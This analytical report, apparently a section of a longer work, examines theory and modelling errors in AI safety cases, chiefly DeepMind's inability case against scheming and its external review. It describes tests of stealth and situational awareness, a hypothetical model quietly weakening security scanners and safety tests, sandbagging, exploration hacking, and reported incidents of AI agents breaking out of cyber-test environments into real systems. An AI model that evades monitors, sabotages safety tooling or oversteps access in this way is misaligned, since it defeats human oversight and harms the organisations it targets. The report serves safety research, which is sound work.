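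Some writers on AI safety cases already separate the two probabilities. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare a safety claim to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun and has been right 19 times out of 20, her prediction deserves 95% confidence. That figure describes her forecasting and is separate from any probability inside the forecast. They also examined a seven-component fragment of a cyber-misuse safety case and found that each component needed 99.3% confidence for the whole fragment to reach 95% (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). They doubt that anyone can justify such confidence in judgements about future events, but point out that several different arguments for the same claim might help.

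Many safety cases do not get as far as this calculation. The fictional robotics company in Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' trial also uses a target of 1 in 10,000 for harm from an AI coding agent. They list as an open doubt that nobody has derived this number or assessed how much confidence it deserves. A reader of that case would have no P(A) to start from and little reason to trust P(X|A).

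There remains the objection that the method applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake too. They agree, and work out how much difference it would make. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. In their own example the estimate becomes

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still a hundred times the report's figure. The reply works so well because the report's figure was so small. With the same 90% doubt, the risk in the AI example comes down from about 1 in 600 to about 1 in 4,000, or two and a half times what the developer stated.

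## What does a theory error in an AI safety argument look like?

A theory error is easy to miss in a published safety case, because the faulty general principle may take up one paragraph while the tests take up most of the paper. Google DeepMind published an unusually clear safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). In it, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly and strategically pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praise DeepMind for setting out its reasoning more explicitly than most developers do, but conclude that it has not established its central premise.

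### Two abilities and sixteen tests

The safety case is an inability argument about two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get round the people and programs that oversee a model. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the model's own deployment, such as the limits on what it may do. The argument has three steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
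2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The logic is valid, because if severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. The two premises need very different support, and each has its own branch in DeepMind's diagram of the case.

Phuong and colleagues support the first premise by comparing AI systems with employees. They argue that companies' oversight of their staff has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to get past it. For situational awareness, they appeal to expert consensus.

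For the second premise, they rely on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model works as a customer-support agent and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To score well, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit them. In "Max Tokens", the model's task requires a long output, but its settings allow only very short ones. It can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its own settings.

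Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on situational awareness and somewhat better on stealth. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it had no successes in 50 trials on 8 of the 11 awareness tests. It succeeded at low rates on 3 of the 5 stealth tests, and Google described its overall stealth performance as moderate.

Phuong and colleagues listed many weaknesses in this argument themselves. The reviewers' own list of defeaters marks ten that DeepMind had already noted, and five of these concern the comparison with employees:

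- A model might be so good at coding or hacking that it could cause harm in ways its overseers would not understand.
- It might act too fast for people to follow.
- It might have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee has, and so need less stealth.
- Its developer might oversee it less closely than staff, especially if people have to review large volumes of AI-written code.
- Economic pressure might lead the developer to accept weaker oversight.

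The other five concern the tests. Each set of tests may be too hard or too specific, and each may underestimate the model's abilities, for instance because of sandbagging. The human scores that DeepMind used for comparison on stealth are also few and noisy. The ten do not include the possibility that severe harm could occur without situational awareness.

Phuong and colleagues call these defeaters important but expect the safety case to hold in the near future. As in the invented coding-agent case, they list defeaters without answering them. They do not estimate how much risk the defeaters leave or explain why that risk is acceptable.

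### Why the first premise belongs to theory

The second premise is about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and further tests of Gemini could confirm or refute it. The first is about misaligned AI systems in general. The reviewers call it "Theory 1", using "theory" in the sense of their own review method. Neither they nor DeepMind use Ord and colleagues' threefold division, so applying it here is this report's interpretation. It fits well because, if a misaligned AI can cause severe harm without having both abilities, correcting the test scores or describing Gemini more accurately would not fix the argument.

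Some invented numbers show how much depends on this premise. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that severe harm really does require both abilities. She also gives each of DeepMind's two findings, that Gemini lacks the stealth and that it lacks the awareness, a 90% chance of being right, and treats the two as independent. The argument is sound if the premise is true and at least one finding is right:

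0.8 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.792, or about 79%.

If DeepMind then improved its tests until each finding was 99% likely to be right, the chance that the argument is sound would rise only to 80%. Better tests could not raise it further, because both findings depend on the same premise.

However, one half of the premise could be true without the other. If severe harm requires situational awareness but not top human-level stealth, a model without situational awareness is still safe, but a model that lacks only stealth is not, even though it would count as safe under DeepMind's argument. The reviewers therefore recommend requiring DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities. The safety case would then hold even if one half of the premise were wrong, but not if a model could cause severe harm without either ability.

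A general premise can also be reused in another safety case. In their later trial of a safety case for a fictional robotics company, Barrett and colleagues reuse this one for a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. They limit it to harm "via scheming" and add the defeater that a misaligned AI without situational awareness can still cause harm. The premise supports one of three lines of argument that together are meant to show that the probability of harm is below 1 in 40,000. A mistake in this premise would affect DeepMind's safety case as well as the robotics company's, unlike a mistake about the company's servers.

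### Do two software accidents refute it?

The reviewers looked for cases in which people caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without exceptional stealth. They give two main examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The reviewers put losses in the United Kingdom alone at $2 billion or more, although the headline of the article they cite gives a maximum of £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million.

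In both cases, people with privileged access released a harmful change without needing to deceive anyone, and ordinary controls failed to stop it. Barrett and colleagues treat this as evidence against DeepMind's supporting claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Without that claim, there is less reason to think that an AI would need top human-level stealth.

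The strength of the examples depends partly on what counts as severe harm. In another paper, DeepMind describes it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a more definite threshold, so they chose losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' financial threshold. Losses from the CrowdStrike outage exceeded it, but DeepMind could reasonably deny that the outage significantly harmed humanity.

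A more basic difficulty is that both events were accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerns a model that acts covertly and on purpose. Accidents do not directly show how much skill deliberate sabotage requires.

The CrowdStrike outage does provide some evidence, because it shows that a sufficiently harmful change can pass ordinary controls. Someone with the same access who wanted to cause the outage could have submitted the same update. They would have had to hide their intention, but the update itself would have looked like an honest mistake, since the real one was. They would not have needed to stay hidden afterwards, because the damage was immediate.

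But accidents on this scale are rare among all the updates that software companies release, and the examples leave out dangerous changes that reviewers caught. An accident takes only one failure of oversight among a great many changes, whereas a saboteur has to find a harmful change and get that one accepted, and may be caught if the attempt fails. An AI that submits thousands of changes would have more attempts than a person, which is one of the defeaters DeepMind listed, but each failed attempt would also give its overseers another chance to notice a pattern.

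The examples also fit some threats better than others. DeepMind considers three ways a scheming model might cause severe harm: sabotaging code, research and people's decisions. The two accidents resemble code sabotage. We can learn little from them about research sabotage, in which a model might have to produce false results that experts go on believing for months.

Whether the accidents refute DeepMind's argument therefore depends on which claim is meant. The supporting claim about humans is not limited to intentional harm, so the CrowdStrike outage contradicts it if the outage counts as severe. The top-level claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is not limited to scheming either. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made it this broad on purpose, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.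 Accidents are fair counter-examples to that assumption. If the claim covers only severe harm through scheming, the subject of most of DeepMind's paper, the accidents weaken the case for the premise but do not refute it.

A deliberate insider would be a better counter-example. The review briefly mentions the Société Générale case, presumably the 2008 scandal in which a trader at the French bank hid unauthorised positions that cost it billions of euros. The reviewers say the case did not involve top human-level covert behaviour, but they give no details. DeepMind could reply that anyone who hid so much must have been exceptionally skilled. Because DeepMind does not define "top human-level stealth" precisely, it could say the same of any successful saboteur, so no historical case could count against the premise.

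The review also describes a hypothetical way a misaligned model could deliberately cause harm with little stealth. Google uses Gemini to write and review code, including code for safety tools. A misaligned model could make a security scanner skip certain files, or slightly loosen the pass mark in a safety test. Each change would be small, and people could not closely check everything the model wrote. Months later, a more capable model could exploit the weakened defences. The reviewers think the first model would probably need situational awareness to choose its targets, but would generally not need stealth because it would produce so much output. They rate the plausibility of this route as low to moderate. It is speculative, but it addresses the premise more directly than the accidents do, because the model acts on purpose.

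Google DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no rebuttal. A possible answer had appeared five months earlier in the company's Gemini 3 Pro report, which limits the premise to severe harm through the three kinds of sabotage. That wording excludes accidents, but it also narrows the conclusion, because a safety case about only those kinds of sabotage cannot support a claim that the model could not cause severe harm by any route.

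### What the cited sources support

DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling, case studies or other empirical evidence for this premise in Phuong and colleagues' paper. They found only the short comparison with employees, which the reviewers call an intuitive analogy.

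That analogy holds only if ordinary oversight was enough to stop people from causing severe harm in the past, developers oversee AI at least as closely as they oversee staff, and AI systems resemble people in the respects that matter for oversight. The accidents are evidence against the first condition, and DeepMind's own list of defeaters casts doubt on the other two.

Phuong and colleagues cite two works as evidence of expert consensus on situational awareness. The first, a 2022 essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes a model that learns to deceive its overseers by reasoning about its training and deployment. According to the reviewers, the essay supports the idea that a model needs some situational awareness to scheme deliberately, but it does not establish how much. The second, a paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann on how training can produce misaligned systems, treats situational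 awareness as important for deception. It also discusses failures that do not require situational awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong elsewhere. Phuong and colleagues use the point about deception but omit these failures.

They also cite three papers to show that researchers disagree about the level and type of awareness needed. Two mainly measure situational awareness and do not specify the level at which it becomes dangerous. The third, by an earlier DeepMind team, connects a model's self-knowledge with its ability to act on it. The reviewers conclude that this literature supports at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, and does not show that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm.

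This criticism is more damaging than the accidents. Whether CrowdStrike is a good counter-example is open to argument, but the burden of proof is on the developer, and DeepMind has provided little evidence for a premise on which its whole case depends. The premise may still be true. It is quite plausible that a scheming model would need some awareness of its situation and some ability to hide, but the level of stealth the premise assumes is doubtful. If a model could do severe harm with the stealth of an ordinary dishonest employee, showing that it is less stealthy than the best humans would not establish that it is safe.

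The review lowers P(T), Ord and colleagues' notation for the probability that the theory is adequate, but it does not demonstrate a theory error the way the discovery of radioactivity did for Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age.

### A different doubt about the tests

Even if the premise is true, DeepMind must still show that Gemini lacks one of the two abilities in actual use. For each test result, the reviewers asked how much more likely that result would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it.

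They judged that the tests moderately support two narrow claims, that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and that it does not reliably behave in the situationally aware ways the tasks measure. They found only weak support for the claims the safety case needs, that the model lacks these abilities to the degree that matters in deployment.

The reviewers published no figures for this comparison because they considered the probabilities too subjective. An invented example shows how much these probabilities can affect the conclusion. A reader starts out 50% confident that a model lacks an ability. If the model's pattern of failures is five times as likely from a model without the ability as from one with it, her confidence should rise to 83%. If the pattern is only 1.2 times as likely, her confidence should rise to about 55%.

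The awareness tests are weak evidence partly because they are so alike. In nine of the eleven, the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and reading logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it gives up too soon or uses tools badly. Most of the tests run in a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds up over many sessions using stored memory.

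The stealth tests vary more in quality. The reviewers give most weight to two tests, one where the model has to cover its tracks and one where it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system misses it. Failure at the customer-support task is less informative, because a model that plans badly would fail it even if it were good at stealth. The decision sabotage test measures persuasion as much as stealth, and its results are not very reassuring, because current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

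The main problem is that the tested system differs from the deployed one. DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself, but an employee might use it with memory, access to internal tools and software that divides a job into many small steps. The surrounding software might give the model information it could not have found alone, or split a harmful act into steps that each look innocent.

This is a modelling doubt. DeepMind might remove it by describing the deployed system more accurately and testing that system, while keeping the principle that severe harm requires stealth and awareness. Better tests would not remove the doubt about the principle itself. A safety case needs both support for the principle and evidence that Gemini lacks either ability, because neither establishes the other.

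The reviewers also make a more general objection to the tests, which is that in other industries, safety cases for systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. No known method can establish such a figure just by observing how an opaque system behaves. If they are right, this would be a second theory error, because even perfectly realistic behavioural tests would be inadequate. But the objection depends on the maximum failure probability that counts as acceptable. DeepMind does not state one, and the 0.1% ceiling that Clymer and colleagues use as an example is a million times looser than the reviewers' figure. Behavioural tests that cannot establish the reviewers' figure alone may therefore still be useful for some decisions.

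### Does DeepMind still rely on the argument?

Google DeepMind was still using the argument in November 2025, in its Gemini 3 Pro report. It reported that the new model solved 3 of the 11 awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests, though the report elsewhere gives the number of stealth tests as five and doesn't explain the difference. Overall, the model performed similarly to the Gemini 2.5 models, with notable gains on two awareness tests and a much lower score on one stealth test. DeepMind concluded that the model still lacked the necessary abilities.

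DeepMind relied on this argument when outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Its experts accepted that this might affect users in rare situations, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. If severe harm is possible at lower levels of those abilities than DeepMind assumed, this reassurance is much weaker.

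Google DeepMind had not made these tests a formal condition of release. The misalignment thresholds in its September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* were exploratory and illustrative, and had no explicit criteria for accepting risk. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise. This affects how severely to judge the safety case, because a gap does more harm in the grounds for a release than in a research paper.

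Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) treats the two abilities more formally, setting a "tracked" level at which misalignment risks may begin to arise. The company considers the risk from a model that reaches none of its thresholds acceptable, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This is still an inability argument, but for a model that reaches the tracked level, DeepMind can also consider its own defences and the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave.

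DeepMind has also changed the underlying theory. It now says that misalignment risks may become severe at higher thresholds, defined by a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research. The tracked level requires enough stealth to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds much easier than matching the best humans. DeepMind had already used that wording for a threshold in 2025, while the safety case required stealth at the level of the best humans. The lower requirement would address some of the reviewers' concerns if DeepMind could measure whether a model met it. A commentary called *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level.

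Evidence about a model's propensities could make a safety argument less dependent on the inability premise. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in as much as 8% when an automated auditor actively tried to provoke misbehaviour. It also reports notably more reasoning related to scheming in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. These figures would belong in a trustworthiness argument, but rates this high would not make it a strong one.

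DeepMind's inability argument will also get harder to make as its models improve. Its safety case depends on the models lacking situational awareness, planning ability and an understanding of other people's beliefs. The reviewers point out that these abilities make a model more useful, so the company is working to create them.

### A safety case built mainly on theory

DeepMind's argument combines one general premise with many tests of a particular model. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute instead use theory about training as their central evidence, and they describe their paper as the first safety case sketch to do so. They assume a slightly superhuman system that could cause great harm, and ask how a developer might argue that its training has made it honest enough not to cause that harm.

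The system is an AI research agent that works inside an AI company. During training, two copies of it debate the answer to a question. One copy, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. A simulated human judge settles the final points, and training rewards the debaters accordingly. This is meant to make honesty the winning strategy, even on questions too hard for a person to answer.

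In use, the agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Meanwhile, the agent continues to debate its actions and learn from the results. The safety case makes four key claims:

| Key claim | Support it needs | What the sketch offers |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its strategy | Proof that realistic training can get there, and evidence that the agent is not avoiding strategies that would earn high rewards | A result for simpler games, and ideas for obtaining the evidence |
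| At that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases | Proof that a short debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive one, and reasons to trust the exhaustive one | A debate method still awaiting publication, and partial arguments |
| The error rate stays low during use | Evidence that training continues often enough and in the right way | A plan for continued training |
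| The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate | Analysis of this particular datacentre and a calculation of the likely number of harmful actions | An outline for one of three threats, research sabotage |

The first two claims consist mostly of unproved general principles about training. Observing that training has stopped improving the agent is not enough, because the debaters may have settled into a poor strategy. The main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain good strategies so that training will not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues have only a hunch that this is the main way the first claim could fail, and they leave its evidence box blank. They do not yet know how to rule out exploration hacking.

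The second claim depends on an imaginary debate that explores every argument and counterargument. Nobody could run that debate, so the real one follows a single path. Like one game of Go between two players, it gives some indication of which side is better. A dishonest debater might exploit this with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. The new method is supposed to make that a losing strategy, but it assumes that small changes in the estimated probabilities do not alter the final answer, and the evidence box for this assumption is also blank.

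Earlier theory does not fill these gaps. One theorem shows that debaters with unlimited computing power and perfect play could answer an enormous range of questions for a judge with limited time. Real systems have limited computing power, so the theorem may be correct and still be an inadequate theory for a real AI system. Experiments have found that debate improves judges' accuracy when the debaters have information that the judges lack, but so far this benefit has not carried over to debates in which that advantage is small or absent.

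The third claim is partly about setting up the training correctly, but it also relies on a general result about learning from mistakes. Write ρ for the most that any single decision can cost, k for the delay before retraining, T for the number of decisions and ε′ for the error rate that debate training leaves behind. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, might be at most on the order of

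ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term covers losses before the agent adapts to new conditions. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its average per decision shrinks. The second term covers errors that the training cannot correct, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Over a long deployment, the second term will account for most of the loss, however often the developers retrain the agent. The third claim therefore cannot compensate for a failure of the second.

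The fourth claim is mostly about a particular setting, so an error there would usually be a modelling error. The developer has to show that effective sabotage would take many bad actions, and that the agent could not take that many before the reset. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 1%, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in one run. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about 1 in 5 million. If the developer knows only the average, the chance could be as high as 1 in 3, because the agent might make no errors in most runs and 30 in the rest. A scheming agent would have reason to concentrate its errors like this, so the developer cannot simply assume they are independent.

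Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can make a strong argument from this sketch with current techniques. Since they don't claim to have shown that any system is safe, leaving the sketch's principles unproved is not a theory error. A developer would make a theory error if it relied on those principles for a real deployment and they proved inadequate. Their blank boxes make the weakness easy to see. In DeepMind's diagram, the corresponding place for situational awareness is labelled "expert consensus", and the reviewers had to read the cited papers to discover how little that consensus supported.

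## What does a modelling error in an AI safety argument look like?

A developer can start from a sound principle and still reach a false conclusion by misapplying it to a particular AI system. Inability arguments about misuse, for example, rely on the principle that a system unable to perform the steps of an attack cannot help anyone carry it out. To apply this principle, a developer must decide which attacks to consider, choose tasks that stand in for them, get the system's best performance on those tasks, and describe the system and setting that people will use. A modelling error can occur at any of these four points. The developers and researchers in the examples that follow do not use Ord and colleagues' division, so calling the faults in those examples modelling errors is an interpretation.

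### From a threat to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out an inability argument about cyberattacks for an imaginary system, in enough detail to show where each mistake could occur. They chose cyberattacks because experts already understood the near-term threat fairly well, and inability because it was the simplest kind of argument and the one developers mostly relied on at the time.

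The top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues attached no number to it because they thought that linking test scores to a numerical risk would suggest a rigour nobody could yet achieve. Under this claim, they divided attacks into conventional and novel ones. A developer can test for conventional attacks but does not know what to test for novel ones, so it promises to watch for those after release and to take the system offline if necessary.

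For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models (the template's name for threat models), each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The developer needs to examine only the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

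The developer then chooses proxy tasks. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. One set covers finding weaknesses and the other covers exploiting them, and each has pass marks for different levels of attacker. Finally, the developer runs the tests and argues that, because the system scored below the apprentice's pass mark, it cannot turn a non-expert into an apprentice, and this attack is therefore of no concern.

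| Step | What the developer has to claim | Modelling error that would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risk models | The list includes the easiest routes to serious harm | Harm comes by a route that is not on the list |
| Choosing proxy tasks and pass marks | A system that fails the exercises could not give real help | The exercises differ from the real work in a way that matters |
| Running the tests | The testers got as much out of the system as real attackers would | Attackers use better tools, more attempts or further training |
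| Describing the deployment | The tested system and its setting match those in use | People use it with other software, permissions or safeguards |

### Paths that nobody listed

Goemans and colleagues require the developer to justify its list of risk models. They say the list may be incomplete because governments keep some attack methods secret, and they suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities, which may know about these methods.

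A larger gap is that the template considers only human attackers. Goemans and colleagues leave AI systems that act on their own to future research and call such abilities "speculative at this stage". That judgement was reasonable in 2024, and they stated it openly. A developer that filled in the same template in the summer of 2026 would have left out the route by which AI agents had just broken into several real organisations.

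The template is also meant to inform deployment decisions, but those break-ins happened earlier, during the kind of test that provides the evidence for a safety case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a practice range containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", but that a capable agent is a substantial threat even in an environment that holds nothing sensitive. A complete threat model therefore has to include the testing itself.

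A developer can add a route to the list and still not test the circumstances in which it matters. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said it had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Its models had encountered that situation by accident. Anthropic has since added such a test, and expects that other gaps remain.

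### Practice tasks and real ones

Even when a proxy task closely resembles the real one, the developer can set the pass mark wrongly. Suppose ordinary apprentices would solve 40% of a set of exercises, but the developer recruits unusually good ones, who solve 60%, and uses their score as the pass mark. A non-expert who solves 50% with the system's help would fall below the pass mark but do better than the typical apprentice. The developer would record that the system passed the safety test, even though it gave the help the test was meant to rule out. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to choose tasks at which the system does badly.

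How long a model works on a task also matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations based on the failures.

These errors make a system look safer than it is, but a proxy can also overstate danger. The best evidence comes from biology, where leading language models had outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Many people inferred that the models would help novices do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that inference in a laboratory.

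Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had safety training and a four-hour lesson on using language models, but received no protocols or training in laboratory technique. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

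The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did in the AI group and 5 of 76 (6.6%) did in the internet group. This difference is well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

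So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the results were in, they therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI making novices somewhat less likely to succeed and with AI making them more than twice as likely to, although the estimated probability of at least some benefit is 85.5%.

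The trial is evidence against treating a model's expert-level score on a written test as a sign that novices using it can do expert-level work, but it does not show that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn hand skills by watching someone. The other explanation is that the novices did not get as much help from the models as they could have. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded an image. If that explains the result, more practised users would have gained more, and the trial itself understates the danger.

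A developer also cannot apply the result to a current system. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the study. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

A developer that overstates danger imposes unnecessary restrictions, which usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous system. But the gap between written tests and laboratory work also weakens reassuring results. If a high score does not reliably mean that a novice will succeed, a developer needs a separate reason to believe that a low score means the novice will fail.

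### Less than the system can do

A test with realistic tasks and a sensible pass mark will still mislead if the testers do not get the system's best performance. Goemans and colleagues divide the possible causes into sandbagging and "prosaic underelicitation", meaning the testers did not try hard enough. How hard they need to try depends on the attacker. Ordinary prompts may be enough for a novice with a chat window, but for a skilled group the testers should add tools and scaffolding, fine-tune the system on relevant examples, and repeat until further work brings little improvement.

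Even then, some attackers may do better. Criminals have reasons to keep their methods secret, and a government may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities on which it could fine-tune the system. The template therefore includes a safety margin in its pass marks, similar to the margin in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the non-profit SecureBio had four business days to assess the biological abilities of OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI had agreed to five, and according to a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. Insufficient effort can hide an ability but cannot create one, so only findings that Astra could not do something deserve less weight because the evaluation was short.

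The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a system succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, which looks reassuringly low. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, and who makes 200 independent attempts, has a chance of

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%,

of succeeding at least once. The 1% is correct, so this is not a calculation error. The developer's mistake is to describe an attacker who tries once.

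OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in during its July 2026 tests mainly to agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort. The agents also shared discoveries and computing power across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, which let them achieve far more than any one agent could. An evaluator who had tested a single agent for a short time would have measured much weaker capabilities.

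Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to sandbag. That judgement is now harder to rely on, because evaluators worry that models can tell when they are being tested.

### A description of some other system

Under the template, the developer must specify how it will release the system, because the same test results can support different conclusions depending on the release method. A developer that runs the system on its own servers can watch for new kinds of attack and switch the system off. If it instead publishes the system for anyone to download, it cannot take back the copies, and the template's whole defence against novel attacks fails.

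The description can also be accurate for most users and wrong for some. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026. A safety case that described these models as always running with the classifiers would have been wrong about those conversations for eleven months, however well the classifiers performed in tests.

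After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it during a cyber exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Both results may be accurate, but a developer that quotes the lower one as evidence about its research environment is using a result from a different system. DeepMind's scheming tests had a milder form of the same weakness.

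### Inability arguments after the findings of 2026

The strongest models can no longer pass the template's central test for cyberattacks, which requires that a model be unable to carry them out even without safeguards. In 2026, several models ran in cyber tests with their usual safeguards removed or reduced. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), ran their own code on 41 of its production servers.

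The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, reported a different kind of case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cyber tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the isolation had not failed. The case is evidence about what the model can and will do once it has a connection.

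OpenAI said that, without sufficient safeguards, its models can now "find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. It confirmed the classification in September. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The company can no longer argue that such a model is safe to train because it lacks the ability to do harm.

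A developer might reply that the template's claim is narrower than these findings. It concerns critical infrastructure, which may be better defended than the organisations that the agents broke into, and an attacker with $1,000, who could probably not pay for the computing that OpenAI's agents used. The attacker's small budget is some reason to discount the Hugging Face example, but less reason to discount Anthropic's incidents, in which single agents got into real companies' systems within 10 to 34 hours of work, using basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. An apprentice with a few weeks would do little better. At the least, the developer should have to show that the remaining obstacles would stop a non-expert with such an agent.

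Developers can still make inability arguments for weaker models and for other kinds of harm. For cyberattacks by the strongest models, they need a control or trustworthiness argument.

### One premise: the test environment is isolated

Developers switch off many safeguards in cyber evaluations to measure what the underlying model can do. As Anthropic admits, this is safe only if they contain the evaluation properly. The argument for running such tests therefore depended heavily on the premise that the test environment was isolated from the internet. The principle is sound, since a model with no route to outside systems cannot break into them, but the test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic were not isolated.

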